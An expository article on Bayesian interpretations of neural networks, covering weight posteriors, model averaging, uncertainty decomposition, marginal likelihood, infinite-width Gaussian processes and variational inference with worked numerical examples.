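# Bayesian interpretations of neural networks: weight posteriors, approximate inference and what they claim about model behaviour

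## From one trained network to a distribution over weights

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output for each input depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Standard practice is to find one good setting of the weights and predict with it. However, a finite set of examples rarely determines a single setting, because many settings fit the examples about equally well and can give different outputs for other inputs. The Bayesian approach therefore assigns a probability to every setting and averages their predictions, weighted by those probabilities. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, used this idea to put error bars on a network's weights and outputs. Neal (1996), in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, computed the averages by random sampling and found no need to keep a network small when data are scarce.

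### Weights, loss and training

A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs takes a grid of pixel values as input. Its output, the prediction, is a probability for "cat", and the remaining probability goes to "dog". Training the network requires labelled photographs and a loss, a number that measures how badly the network fits the labels. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is the sum over all the photographs of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A photograph adds 0.05 to the loss if that probability is 0.95, 0.69 if it is 0.5, and 3.0 if it is 0.05.

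Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The algorithm starts from random weights, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss climbs fastest) and takes a small step the opposite way:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla L(w_t)$$

$w_t$ is all the weights at step $t$, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard version, computes each gradient on a small random batch of the data. Two runs from different random starts normally end with different weights.

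A trained network returns an answer for any input, whatever its final weights are. Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that still produces a value when given a picture of a pizza.

### Bayes' rule for weights

If we treat the photographs as independent, the probability of the labels in the data set $D$ under a weight setting $w$ is the product of the probabilities that $w$ gives to each correct label. This is the likelihood, $p(D \mid w)$. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the negative logarithm of the likelihood is the cross-entropy summed over the photographs. The weight setting with the lowest loss therefore also has the highest likelihood.

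The Bayesian needs one further ingredient, a prior $p(w)$, which is a probability distribution over the weights chosen before any data come in. Bayes' rule combines the two into the weight posterior:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw$$

The denominator $p(D)$, called the marginal likelihood or evidence, is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. Dividing by it makes the posterior integrate to one.

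Suppose, unrealistically, that only three weight settings were possible, giving networks A, B and C, each with prior probability 1/3. The training data have likelihood 0.02 under A and 0.01 under each of B and C. The evidence is (0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.0133. Dividing each network's prior times likelihood by the evidence gives posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A has the highest posterior probability, so it is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

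A likelihood of 0.02 is not bad for ten photographs, since a typical probability of 0.68 on each correct label multiplies out to about that. Likelihood ratios between weight settings become far more extreme with more data. On 50,000 photographs, a difference of 0.0002 in the average loss makes one setting about 22,000 times as likely as another. The posterior of a real network stays spread out because an enormous number of settings have nearly the same loss, even though any two particular settings may differ a lot in likelihood.

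### The Bayesian model average

To predict the label $y$ of a new input $x$, the Bayesian averages the predictions of all weight settings, each weighted by its posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

This is the Bayesian model average. Suppose a new photograph arrives, and networks A, B and C give "cat" a probability of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.20. The average is

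0.5 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.60.

The MAP network alone would have given 0.95, even though networks that favour "dog" hold half of the posterior probability. MacKay, in *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks* (1992), called the effect of averaging over the posterior a "moderation" of the most probable classifier's outputs, and reported that it improved performance. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that people may not question a wrong answer given with 95% confidence, whereas high reported uncertainty gives them a reason to step in.

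Averaging can also raise confidence, because it moves the prediction towards those of the other plausible networks. If B and C had both given 0.99, the average would have been 0.97, higher than A's own figure.

### Ordinary training as a MAP estimate

Much of the appeal of the Bayesian reading is that standard training already fits inside it. Take the negative logarithm of Bayes' rule:

$$-\ln p(w \mid D) = -\sum_i \ln p(y_i \mid x_i, w) \; - \; \ln p(w) \; + \; \ln p(D)$$

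The sum on the right is the cross-entropy loss, and the last term does not depend on $w$, so a search for the best weights can ignore it. Now choose a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ for every weight. Its negative logarithm is $\|w\|^2 / 2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, where $\|w\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. The MAP estimate is therefore

$$w_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\min_w \left\{ -\sum_i \ln p(y_i \mid x_i, w) + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \|w\|^2 \right\}$$

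The extra term is weight decay, a penalty on large weights that practitioners add to the loss for non-Bayesian reasons, mainly to stop a network from fitting noise. The equivalence is old and uncontroversial, and *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) and *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) both derive it.

The weight penalty in a training recipe implies a prior over the weights. Practitioners usually average the loss over the $N$ examples and write the penalty as $\frac{\beta}{2}\|w\|^2$. *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning* (2024) accounts for the resulting factor of $N$, which makes the prior variance $1/(N\beta)$. With 50,000 images and a $\beta$ of 0.0005, the prior standard deviation is 0.2.

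The correspondence holds only for the minimum of the penalised loss, and real training often stops short of that. The prior is also chosen mostly for convenience. As Miani points out, the all-zero setting has a high prior density, although a network with all its weights at zero usually fits the data very badly. The MAP estimate, in the words of *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), "is not fully Bayesian, because it is still a point estimate". In high dimensions, the peak of a distribution can be far from most of its probability mass. For example, nearly all draws from a standard Gaussian over a million weights lie about 1,000 units from the peak.

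### Two kinds of uncertainty

The probability 0.60 could arise in two ways. Every plausible network might give 0.60 because the photograph is blurred and no amount of training would settle what it shows. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data themselves. Or the networks might disagree, as they do in the example, and more training data might show which of them to trust. This is epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data could remove.

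Entropy offers a way to measure the two. For a cat probability $p$ it is

$$H(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p) \ln(1-p)$$

in units called nats. It is zero for a certain prediction and reaches its maximum, 0.693, at $p = 0.5$. The average prediction of 0.60 has an entropy of 0.673, which is the total uncertainty. The three networks taken singly have entropies of 0.199, 0.611 and 0.500, and the posterior-weighted mean of these is 0.377. That mean is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that would remain on average if someone revealed which network was right. The remainder, 0.673 − 0.377 = 0.296, is the epistemic part. In information theory it is the mutual information between the label and the weights. If all three networks had given 0.60, the total would still have been 0.673 but the epistemic part would have been zero.

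Gillis and Trappenberg warn that this split is a modelling convention and that the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the chosen class of models. The example shows a related difficulty, which is that the supposedly irreducible aleatoric part is itself an estimate that changes with the posterior. It would fall from 0.377 to 0.199 if further data singled out network A, and rise to 0.611 if they singled out network B.

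### Why nobody can compute the integral

With three networks, the evidence is a sum of three terms. For a real network, it is an integral with as many dimensions as the network has weights. Trying ten values for each of 100 weights would take 10<sup>100</sup> evaluations, and ordinary networks have millions of weights or more. The integral also has no closed-form solution, because the weights affect the output through layers of nonlinear functions. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) notes that this problem arises in computing both the evidence and the prediction.

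The posterior also has an awkward shape because its peaks repeat. Swapping two hidden units (the network's intermediate values) in the same layer, along with their weights, leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 100 units has about 10<sup>158</sup> orderings, and each peak recurs in all of them.

Comparing two settings, however, is easy because the evidence cancels from the ratio of their posteriors. Network A is twice as probable as B because 0.02 is twice 0.01. Sampling algorithms use this to draw settings from the posterior without computing the evidence. The plain average of the predictions from these draws estimates the Bayesian model average. It needs no weighting because more probable settings are drawn more often.

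The benchmark in *probly* (2026) uses 100 draws. In the cat example, an average over 100 draws would typically miss the true 0.60 by about 0.035. That error depends on how much the predictions vary and on the number of draws, but not on the number of weights. The hard part is drawing from the right distribution. The *probly* benchmark draws from a Gaussian that approximates the posterior and treats every weight as independent.

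### Scoring the probabilities

We can't tell from one photograph whether 0.60 was a better prediction than 0.95. The standard score is the log-likelihood on data not used in training, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, averaged over examples. Higher is better. If the photograph shows a cat, the MAP network scores −0.05 and the model average scores −0.51. If it shows a dog, the scores are −3.00 and −0.92. Over many photographs of this kind, the MAP network scores higher only if more than about 82% of them are cats. Both predictions have the same accuracy, since both pick "cat".

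Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, classes the log-likelihood as a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. Calibration is a more specific property, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among all predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. Researchers usually measure the shortfall with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort $N$ predictions into bins $B_i$ of similar confidence and average the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

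$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i \frac{|B_i|}{N} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_i) - \text{conf}(B_i) \bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 600 predictions at 95% confidence, of which 480 are correct, and 400 predictions at 60% confidence, of which 240 are correct. The first bin has a gap of 0.15 and the second has none, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. A classifier that gives every photograph a 0.5 probability of showing a cat has an ECE of zero if half the photographs show cats, even though it cannot tell which ones do. The ECE also varies with the number of bins, and Valdenegro-Toro notes that no best number exists. An ECE therefore means little unless it is reported with a log-likelihood.

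All of these scores describe performance only on the data used to compute them. The data a network is used on may differ from its training data, as when a network trained on photographs has to classify drawings or photographs from a different camera. This difference is called distribution shift, and a network that was well calibrated before it may not be afterwards. Bayesian methods might help here, because weight settings that agree on the training data may disagree on data far from it, which would raise the epistemic uncertainty where it ought to be high.

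### Four claims that need separate evidence

Writing down a posterior over the weights requires few commitments, but people disagree about what follows from it. Those who call their work Bayesian defend at least four different claims.

The most familiar claim is that averaging over the posterior gives better predictions and better-calibrated probabilities than a single trained network. The tutorial abstract *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Model Construction* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2020) attributes the gain to underspecification: averaging should matter most when many different weight settings fit the data well, as is normal for neural networks. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*, extend the case to overconfident language models and regard scalability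 as the main obstacle. It would count against the claim if an accurately computed posterior average failed to predict better than a single network.

A further claim is that approximations requiring little compute deliver most of the benefit of exact averaging. These approximations could fail even if exact averaging works. They could also predict well without resembling the posterior, in which case their success may have little to do with Bayes. Gillis and Trappenberg note that such approximations often differ substantially from the best reference posteriors available.

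Another claim is that ordinary training with SGD from random starting points already reaches each solution with about the probability the posterior gives it. If so, the posterior would help explain why trained networks work on new data at all, whether or not anyone averages predictions over it.

The last claim is that the shape of the posterior around a trained network, in particular how many directions in weight space the data constrain, shows what the network has learned. Someone could accept this without being interested in uncertainty estimates. All four claims are separate from the question of whether a trained network with fixed weights handles the evidence in its input as a Bayesian reasoner would.

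## The view that predictions should be averaged over all plausible weights

The argument that averaging beats using a single trained network is that, if several weight settings are still plausible after training, a prediction from one of them doesn't take the others into account. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, call the formula for the model average uncontroversial because it follows from the sum and product rules of probability, but there are disputes about what goes into the formula.

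### Averaging as a decision rule

MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, separates inference, which assigns probabilities, from decision theory, which uses them to choose the action with the lowest expected loss. The case for averaging comes from putting the two together. Let $\ell(a, y)$ be the cost of taking action $a$ when the true label is $y$. The expected cost under the posterior is

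$$\int \sum_y \ell(a,y)\, p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw = \sum_y \ell(a,y)\, p(y \mid x, D)$$

Only the model average appears on the right-hand side, so anyone who accepts the posterior and wants the lowest expected loss has to act on that average.

In the cat-and-dog example, the MAP network gave "cat" a probability of 0.95 and the average gave 0.60. Suppose the loss is 10 for labelling a dog "cat", 3 for labelling a cat "dog", and 1 for passing the photograph to a person. With the MAP network's probability, "cat" has an expected loss of 0.5, the lowest of the three options. With the average, the expected loss is 4 for "cat", 1.8 for "dog" and 1 for asking a person, so the photograph should go to a person. Papamarkou and colleagues list handling errors of unequal severity and deferring to a human expert among the advantages of Bayesian methods.

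The decision above depends only on the 0.60. The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty matters when choosing whether to postpone that decision and collect more training data.

It is a theorem that the average has the lowest expected loss if the prior and the likelihood are right, but nobody believes that they are exactly right for a neural network. The average also assumes that one weight setting is the true one, and it includes many settings because the data have not yet shown which. Wilson and Izmailov point out that this differs from ensembles that combine models to make a richer one. With more data, the Bayesian average collapses onto a single hypothesis, even if a mixture would have described the world better.

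### When averaging should change the answer

Ordinary training crudely approximates this average by putting all the posterior probability on one setting of the weights. According to Wilson and Izmailov, this does no harm if the posterior has a sharp peak and the predictions hardly vary across it. They argue that the opposite is true of modern networks, because the many settings that fit the data compute different functions. Averaging should then improve accuracy as well as calibration, because the different mistakes of good networks partly cancel out.

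Averaging the predictions of two weight settings adds almost nothing if both give the same outputs, even when both have high posterior density. Wilson and Izmailov conclude that someone with limited compute should look for varied functions rather than faithful posterior samples. They therefore count deep ensembles (several networks trained from different random starts, with their predictions averaged) as approximate Bayesian averaging, although the method's inventors presented it as a non-Bayesian alternative.

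They tested this on a regression problem small enough for a near-exact answer, using a network with three hidden layers of ten units. The reference combined 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an algorithm that samples the exact posterior if run long enough. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to the reference than mean-field variational inference did, which fits a single Gaussian with every weight independent. The variational fit's predictions were far too confident in the gaps between clusters of data, and drawing more samples from it did not help. Because the problem is tiny, the result illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence about the size of the effect in large networks.

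### The marginal likelihood and the Occam factor

So far the evidence $p(D)$ has only been the number that makes the posterior integrate to one. MacKay gave it a second job, comparing models. A model $M$ here means an architecture together with a prior over its weights, so the same network with two different priors counts as two models. Bayes' rule applies to models as it does to weights:

$$\frac{p(M_1 \mid D)}{p(M_2 \mid D)} = \frac{p(M_1)}{p(M_2)} \times \frac{p(D \mid M_1)}{p(D \mid M_2)}$$

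If the two models start out equally probable, the ratio of their marginal likelihoods gives their relative probability after seeing the data. The simpler model can have the higher marginal likelihood even when both fit the data perfectly. A model's probabilities for all possible data sets must add up to one, so a model that could have produced many different data sets has less probability to assign to each.

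MacKay illustrates the marginal likelihood with the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. A simple theory is that each number equals the previous one plus a fixed integer. If the starting number and the fixed integer are each equally likely to be any integer from −50 to 50, there are 101 × 101 possible sequences. Only one matches, so the theory's marginal likelihood is 1/101², or about 0.0001.

The flexible theory is that each number comes from the previous one, $x$, by a rule of the form $cx^3 + dx^2 + e$, where $c$, $d$ and $e$ are fractions. With $c = -1/11$, $d = 9/11$ and $e = 23/11$ it reproduces the sequence exactly. MacKay lets each numerator run from −50 to 50 and each denominator from 1 to 50, and counts the ways of writing the three fractions (4, 4 and 2). The marginal likelihood is

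$$\frac{1}{101} \times \frac{4}{101 \times 50} \times \frac{4}{101 \times 50} \times \frac{2}{101 \times 50} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{-12}$$

The odds are about forty million to one in favour of the simple theory, even without any prior preference for simplicity. They depend on the assumed ranges, and would drop to about four million to one if the added integer could be anything from −500 to 500. MacKay accepts this and replies that no inference is possible without assumptions.

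For a model with continuous weights the same effect appears as a ratio of widths. Take a single weight $w$ with a flat prior of width $\sigma_w$, and suppose the data narrow it down to a range of width $\sigma_{w|D}$ around the best value $\hat{w}$. The integral is then roughly a height times a width:

$$p(D \mid M) \approx p(D \mid \hat{w}, M) \times \frac{\sigma_{w|D}}{\sigma_w}$$

MacKay calls the ratio on the right the Occam factor, after the principle of preferring simple explanations. Suppose an extra weight makes the best-fit likelihood 20 times higher, its prior width is 10 and its posterior width is 0.1. The Occam factor is 0.01, so adding the weight reduces the marginal likelihood to a fifth, and the comparison favours the model without it. With a prior width of 1, the factor would be 0.1 and the marginal likelihood would double.

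A weight that the data do not constrain at all has an Occam factor of 1 and costs nothing, which is why a count of the weights is a poor measure of complexity. MacKay (1991), in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, replaces it with an effective number of parameters:

$$\gamma = \sum_a \frac{\lambda_a}{\lambda_a + \alpha}$$

Here $\lambda_a$ is the curvature of the data loss along direction $a$ in weight space and $\alpha$ is the strength of the weight decay. Each term lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the data, rather than the prior, determine the weights' value along that direction. With $\alpha = 1$ and curvatures of 99, 1 and 0.01, three weights count as about 1.5 parameters.

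MacKay tested the idea on a hundred small networks of varying complexity, all trained on the same interpolation problem. The networks that fitted the training data best did not have the lowest test error, but the marginal likelihood tracked test error closely. This made the marginal likelihood attractive, because computing it needed no held-out data. The correlation was much weaker when one weight-decay strength applied to all the weights, and MacKay noted that nobody had yet established a theoretical link between the marginal likelihood and performance on new data.

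Some Bayesians don't use Occam's razor to choose simpler models. A statistics blog post, *david mackay and occams razor* (2011), argues for keeping the whole model and shrinking some coefficients towards zero. Wilson and Izmailov take a similar view, and they quote a later paper in which MacKay himself recommends putting every imaginable possibility into the model. For Wilson and Izmailov, a good model has wide support, meaning that it gives some probability to a great many data sets, and inductive biases that put most of the probability on the plausible ones.

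### Where the marginal likelihood goes wrong

The most thorough criticism comes from people who favour averaging. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, a group that includes Wilson, accept that the marginal likelihood is the right tool for testing fixed hypotheses. They deny that it shows which network will predict best after training. Their argument uses an exact decomposition:

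$$\ln p(D \mid M) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(D_i \mid D_1, \dots, D_{i-1}, M)$$

Each term in the log marginal likelihood scores the model's prediction of one example after it has learned from the examples before it. The late terms resemble a test on new data, while the early terms mostly reflect how good the prior was, but all terms count equally. Suppose a model with a vague prior scores 8 worse than another model on the first example and 0.1 better on every later one. Its marginal likelihood only catches up after 80 more examples, even though it predicts better from the second example on.

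Lotfi and colleagues built an example from sums of sine and cosine waves in which the marginal likelihood favoured the model that predicted worse. They generated 100 noisy points from a curve with nine frequencies and compared a nine-frequency model with a three-frequency model that could not represent the curve. All the coefficients had the same broad prior. The log marginal likelihood was 53.8 for the small model and 28.9 for the large one, or odds of about 65 billion to one in favour of the small model. The large model predicted better once it had seen about 50 points, but the small one had the higher marginal likelihood until there were 297. A third model, with nine frequencies and a prior that shrank the coefficients of the higher ones, did well at every sample size. So the large model's marginal likelihood was low because of its broad prior, which no longer mattered for its predictions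 at 100 points.

Their test on real networks covered 25 convolutional and residual networks, two standard designs for images. It used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, benchmarks of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. With a narrow prior over the weights, networks with a higher estimated marginal likelihood had higher test accuracy. As the prior widened, the correlation turned negative, although the prior's width hardly affected the accuracy of the averaged predictions. Tuning a separate prior width for each layer restored a positive correlation, much as MacKay's early result would suggest.

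This experiment is weaker evidence against the marginal likelihood itself than the wave example, where the calculation is exact. For real networks, Lotfi and colleagues had to use the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on the MAP estimate whose spread is set by the curvature of the loss there. As they point out, the approximation captures only one peak of the posterior and penalises networks for having many weights, so it may have caused some of the misranking.

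Their remedy is to drop the early terms. The conditional marginal likelihood is the probability of the later examples given the first $m - 1$:

$$\ln p(D_{\geq m} \mid D_{<m}, M) = \sum_{i=m}^{n} \ln p(D_i \mid D_1, \dots, D_{i-1}, M)$$

In the wave example, conditioning on 85 of the 100 points reversed the ranking in favour of the nine-frequency model. Across the 25 networks, the conditional version correlated positively with test accuracy for both narrow and wide priors. The largest convolutional networks were outliers because they were badly calibrated. Lotfi and colleagues call the conditional version a partial remedy. Its drawback is that it resembles ordinary validation on held-out data, and anyone who tunes a model against it can overfit to it.

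This criticism does not defeat the case for averaging, because the marginal likelihood does not measure how well the average predicts. Its logarithm equals the mean log-likelihood of individual posterior samples minus a penalty for how far the posterior is from the prior. In the example of networks A, B and C, the mean log-likelihood is −4.26 and the penalty is 0.06. Both would be the same if the three networks had agreed about the new photograph, even though averaging would then have had no benefit.

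### What random weights compute

Wilson and Izmailov argue that a prior over weights matters only through the functions it produces. Gaussian weights in $w_0 + w_1 x$ give random straight lines. The same distribution in a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, gives functions that respond to a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears, so most of the information comes from the architecture. They make this argument in reply to the common objection that a Gaussian prior over weights expresses nothing because nobody has beliefs about individual weights.

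As evidence, Wilson and Izmailov cite an experiment by other researchers on CIFAR-10. A simple classifier reached 54% accuracy on raw pixels and 71% when the images first passed through a convolutional network with random, untrained weights. Wilson and Izmailov also drew random weights for a small convolutional network and compared its outputs on handwritten digits. The outputs were more strongly correlated for two images of the same digit than for images of different digits.

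Large networks can fit images with random labels perfectly, but Wilson and Izmailov argue that the prior still favours sensible solutions because it makes random labelings improbable. They estimated the marginal likelihood of a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 while randomising a growing share of the labels. The estimate fell as the share grew, even though the network could still fit every label. They used a Laplace approximation, but a penalty on the number of weights can't explain the trend because the architecture stayed the same.

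The argument for averaging does not establish that the usual prior is a good one. With a prior variance of 10, a single network drawn from the prior assigns nearly all of CIFAR-10 to one class. Wilson and Izmailov regard this as the result of a badly chosen scale, which a little data soon corrects. Papamarkou and colleagues agree that the prior over functions is what matters, but they list the choice of prior as one of the field's two main difficulties, alongside computing the posterior.

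### Networks of infinite width

In one limit the prior over functions has an exact description. Neal worked it out for networks with one hidden layer, and Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended it to deep ones. Consider a network whose output is a bias plus a weighted sum over $N$ hidden units:

$$z(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{N} W_j\, \phi(h_j(x))$$

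Here $h_j(x)$ is the input to unit $j$ and $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The weights $W_j$ are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, and the bias has variance $\sigma_b^2$. The hidden units have independent random weights of their own, so the sum has $N$ independent terms with the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, it becomes Gaussian as $N$ grows. The outputs at any finite set of inputs also become jointly Gaussian, which is the defining property of a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions.

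A Gaussian process with mean zero is fully specified by its kernel $K(x, x')$, the covariance between the outputs at two inputs. A large kernel value means that the function probably takes similar values at both. In a deep network each layer's kernel follows from the one below:

$$K^{l}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(z^{l-1}(x))\, \phi(z^{l-1}(x'))\right]$$

The expectation runs over a two-dimensional Gaussian whose covariances come from $K^{l-1}$. For the popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, it has a closed form:

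$$K^{l}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, \frac{\sqrt{q\,q'}}{2\pi}\, \bigl[\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta\bigr]$$

Here $q$ and $q'$ are the variances of the outputs at the two inputs in layer $l-1$, and $\theta$ is the angle whose cosine is the correlation between those outputs. If $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and $\sigma_b^2 = 0$, two inputs that start with variance 1 and correlation 0 have correlation 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. As such a network gets deeper, the correlation between any two inputs approaches 1, so the kernel no longer distinguishes them.

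Real layers have finite width, but if the weights are Gaussian, each layer's outputs are still exactly Gaussian given the matrix of average products of unit activations in the layer below. Only that matrix fluctuates from one random network to the next. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains in its version of the derivation that the variance of these fluctuations shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the layer width.

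The practical gain is that the integral over the weights, which is hopeless for an ordinary network, now has an exact solution for regression. With training inputs $X$, targets $t$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the prediction at a new input $x_*$ has

$$\text{mean} = K_{*X}(K_{XX} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} t, \qquad \text{variance} = K_{**} - K_{*X}(K_{XX} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} K_{X*}$$

where the subscripts show which pairs of inputs the kernel compares. Suppose there is one training example with target 1, noise variance 0.1 and a kernel value of 0.49 with the new input, both inputs having variance 1. The mean is 0.49/1.1 = 0.45 and the variance drops from 1 to 0.78. A training example with a kernel value of zero would have left the prediction at mean 0 and variance 1.

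Lee and colleagues compared this exact Bayesian prediction with fully connected networks trained by Adam, a variant of SGD. They treated classification as regression on the labels and tuned both methods on validation data. For ReLU networks, the test accuracies on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 were:

| Data set and training examples | Best trained network | Infinite-width Gaussian process |
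|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 | 92.5% | 92.8% |
| MNIST, 10,000 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| MNIST, 50,000 | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 32.3% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | 45.5% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 45,000 | 53.1% | 55.7% |

The accuracy of the trained networks got closer to that of the Gaussian process as the networks got wider. The Gaussian process's predicted variance also tracked the actual errors when Lee and colleagues averaged over groups of 100 test images.

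These are good results for the Bayesian average, but they come from a class of networks that does poorly on photographs. Their 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is well below the 71% that random convolutional features gave. The kernel is also fixed before any data arrive, whereas a finite network can learn during training which inputs to treat as similar. Wilson and Izmailov warn against substituting the infinite limit for real networks for this reason, and note that MacKay had the same worry. The results show that averaging over a neural network's weights can work when the computation is exact, but not whether it also works for networks that learn their own features.

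### What the view predicts

The central prediction is that accurately averaging predictions over the posterior should give higher accuracy and log-likelihood than a single trained network. The gain should be largest where many different functions fit the data, and it should shrink as data accumulate. Uncertainty should also increase with distance from the training data.

Wilson and Izmailov predict that averaging across several basins (separate low-loss regions of weight space) will beat averaging within one, and that performance will improve steadily with network size. Ordinary training often shows double descent instead, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. In their experiments on CIFAR-100 with 20% of the labels reshuffled, double descent appeared under SGD and, more mildly, when they averaged within one basin, but disappeared when they averaged across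 several. They acknowledge that careful tuning of weight decay can also reduce double descent, so the result matches the view's prediction but is not unique to it.

Wilson and Izmailov say they would be very surprised if the posterior given by Bayes' rule worked best for any realistic network. They recommend tuning a temperature $T$, which raises the likelihood to the power $1/T$, because they hold that every model is wrong in some respect. This makes their view harder to test, since it would not count against them if the posterior at $T = 1$ predicted worse than a sharper one. That result would count against anyone who justifies averaging by the theorem about expected loss, which holds only for the posterior that one actually believes.

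Papamarkou and colleagues are more cautious about accuracy. They concede that non-Bayesian methods usually do better on standard image benchmarks, and that if estimating uncertainty takes too much computing power, that power might be better used to improve the network itself. They expect the benefits to show up in sequential tasks such as designing experiments or choosing which data to label, where each decision depends on knowing what the model has yet to learn.

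## The view that a simple fitted distribution is close enough

Nobody can compute the posterior for a real network, so a practical alternative is to choose a family of simple distributions, such as Gaussians, find the member that best matches the posterior, and average over that instead. This search is an optimisation problem, so it can use the same gradients, small random batches and hardware as ordinary training, usually with a modest multiple of the computation.

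*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (Farquhar, 2022) defends the use of approximate posteriors on philosophical grounds. Under the classical arguments that a rational reasoner must follow Bayes' rule, every approximation is irrational, so those arguments can't be used to choose between approximations. Farquhar proposes judging an approximate posterior by its usefulness on tasks that depend on what people want from Bayesian methods, such as learning from a stream of new data or identifying the most informative data. By this standard, a crude distribution can be good enough.

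### The evidence lower bound

Let $q(w)$ be the fitted distribution. The usual measure of its mismatch with the posterior is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p(w \mid D)) = \int q(w) \ln \frac{q(w)}{p(w \mid D)}\, dw$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It contains the posterior, and so the intractable evidence $p(D)$, but Bayes' rule separates the evidence out:

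$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p(w \mid D)) = \ln p(D) - \Bigl\{ \mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(D \mid w)] - \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p(w)) \Bigr\}$$

The evidence does not depend on $q$, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising the expression in braces. This expression is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO) because the divergence is never negative, so the expression can't exceed $\ln p(D)$. Its first term is higher when $q$ puts more probability on weights that fit the data, and its second term lowers the bound as $q$ moves away from the prior. Variational inference means maximising this bound.

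In the example of networks A, B and C, the log evidence is −4.32. A $q$ that gives each network a probability of 1/3 has an ELBO of −4.37, and one that puts all the probability on A has an ELBO of −5.01. These fall short of the log evidence by 0.06 and 0.69, which are the KL divergences from the true posterior of 0.5 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.25 for C.

Because the divergence is an average over $q$, it penalizes $q$ heavily for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but only lightly for missing a whole region of the posterior. A single Gaussian fitted to a posterior with many peaks therefore tends to cover only one of them.

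### Bayes by Backprop

The most common family is the mean-field Gaussian, which treats the weights as independent and gives each one a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$. For a million weights, this takes two million numbers, while a Gaussian that includes correlations between weights takes about 500 billion.

Maximising the ELBO requires the gradient of an average over $q$ while $q$ itself is changing. The reparameterisation trick solves this by writing each weight as $w_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \varepsilon_j$, where $\varepsilon_j$ comes from a standard Gaussian. The randomness no longer depends on $\mu$ or $\sigma$, so ordinary backpropagation can pass through it. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* builds on this an algorithm called Bayes by Backprop, which repeats five steps:

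1. Draw a random $\varepsilon_j$ for every weight.
2. Set $w_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \varepsilon_j$, where $\sigma_j = \ln(1 + e^{\rho_j})$ so that it stays positive.
3. Run the network with these weights on a batch of data and compute $f = \ln q(w) - \ln p(w) - \ln p(D \mid w)$, with the first two terms scaled down to the batch's share of the data.
4. Compute the gradients

$$\Delta_\mu = \frac{\partial f}{\partial w} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \mu}, \qquad \Delta_\rho = \frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\, \frac{\varepsilon}{1 + e^{-\rho}} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \rho}$$

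5. Take a gradient step on $\mu$ and $\rho$.

Suppose a weight has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and the draw is $\varepsilon = -1.2$, so that $w = 0.5 + 0.1 \times (-1.2) = 0.38$. If the loss has a slope of −2 there, it contributes −2 to the gradient for the mean and −2 × −1.2 = 2.4 to the gradient for the standard deviation. Gradient descent on these terms raises the mean and narrows the distribution, because the loss falls as the weight moves from the draw back toward the mean.

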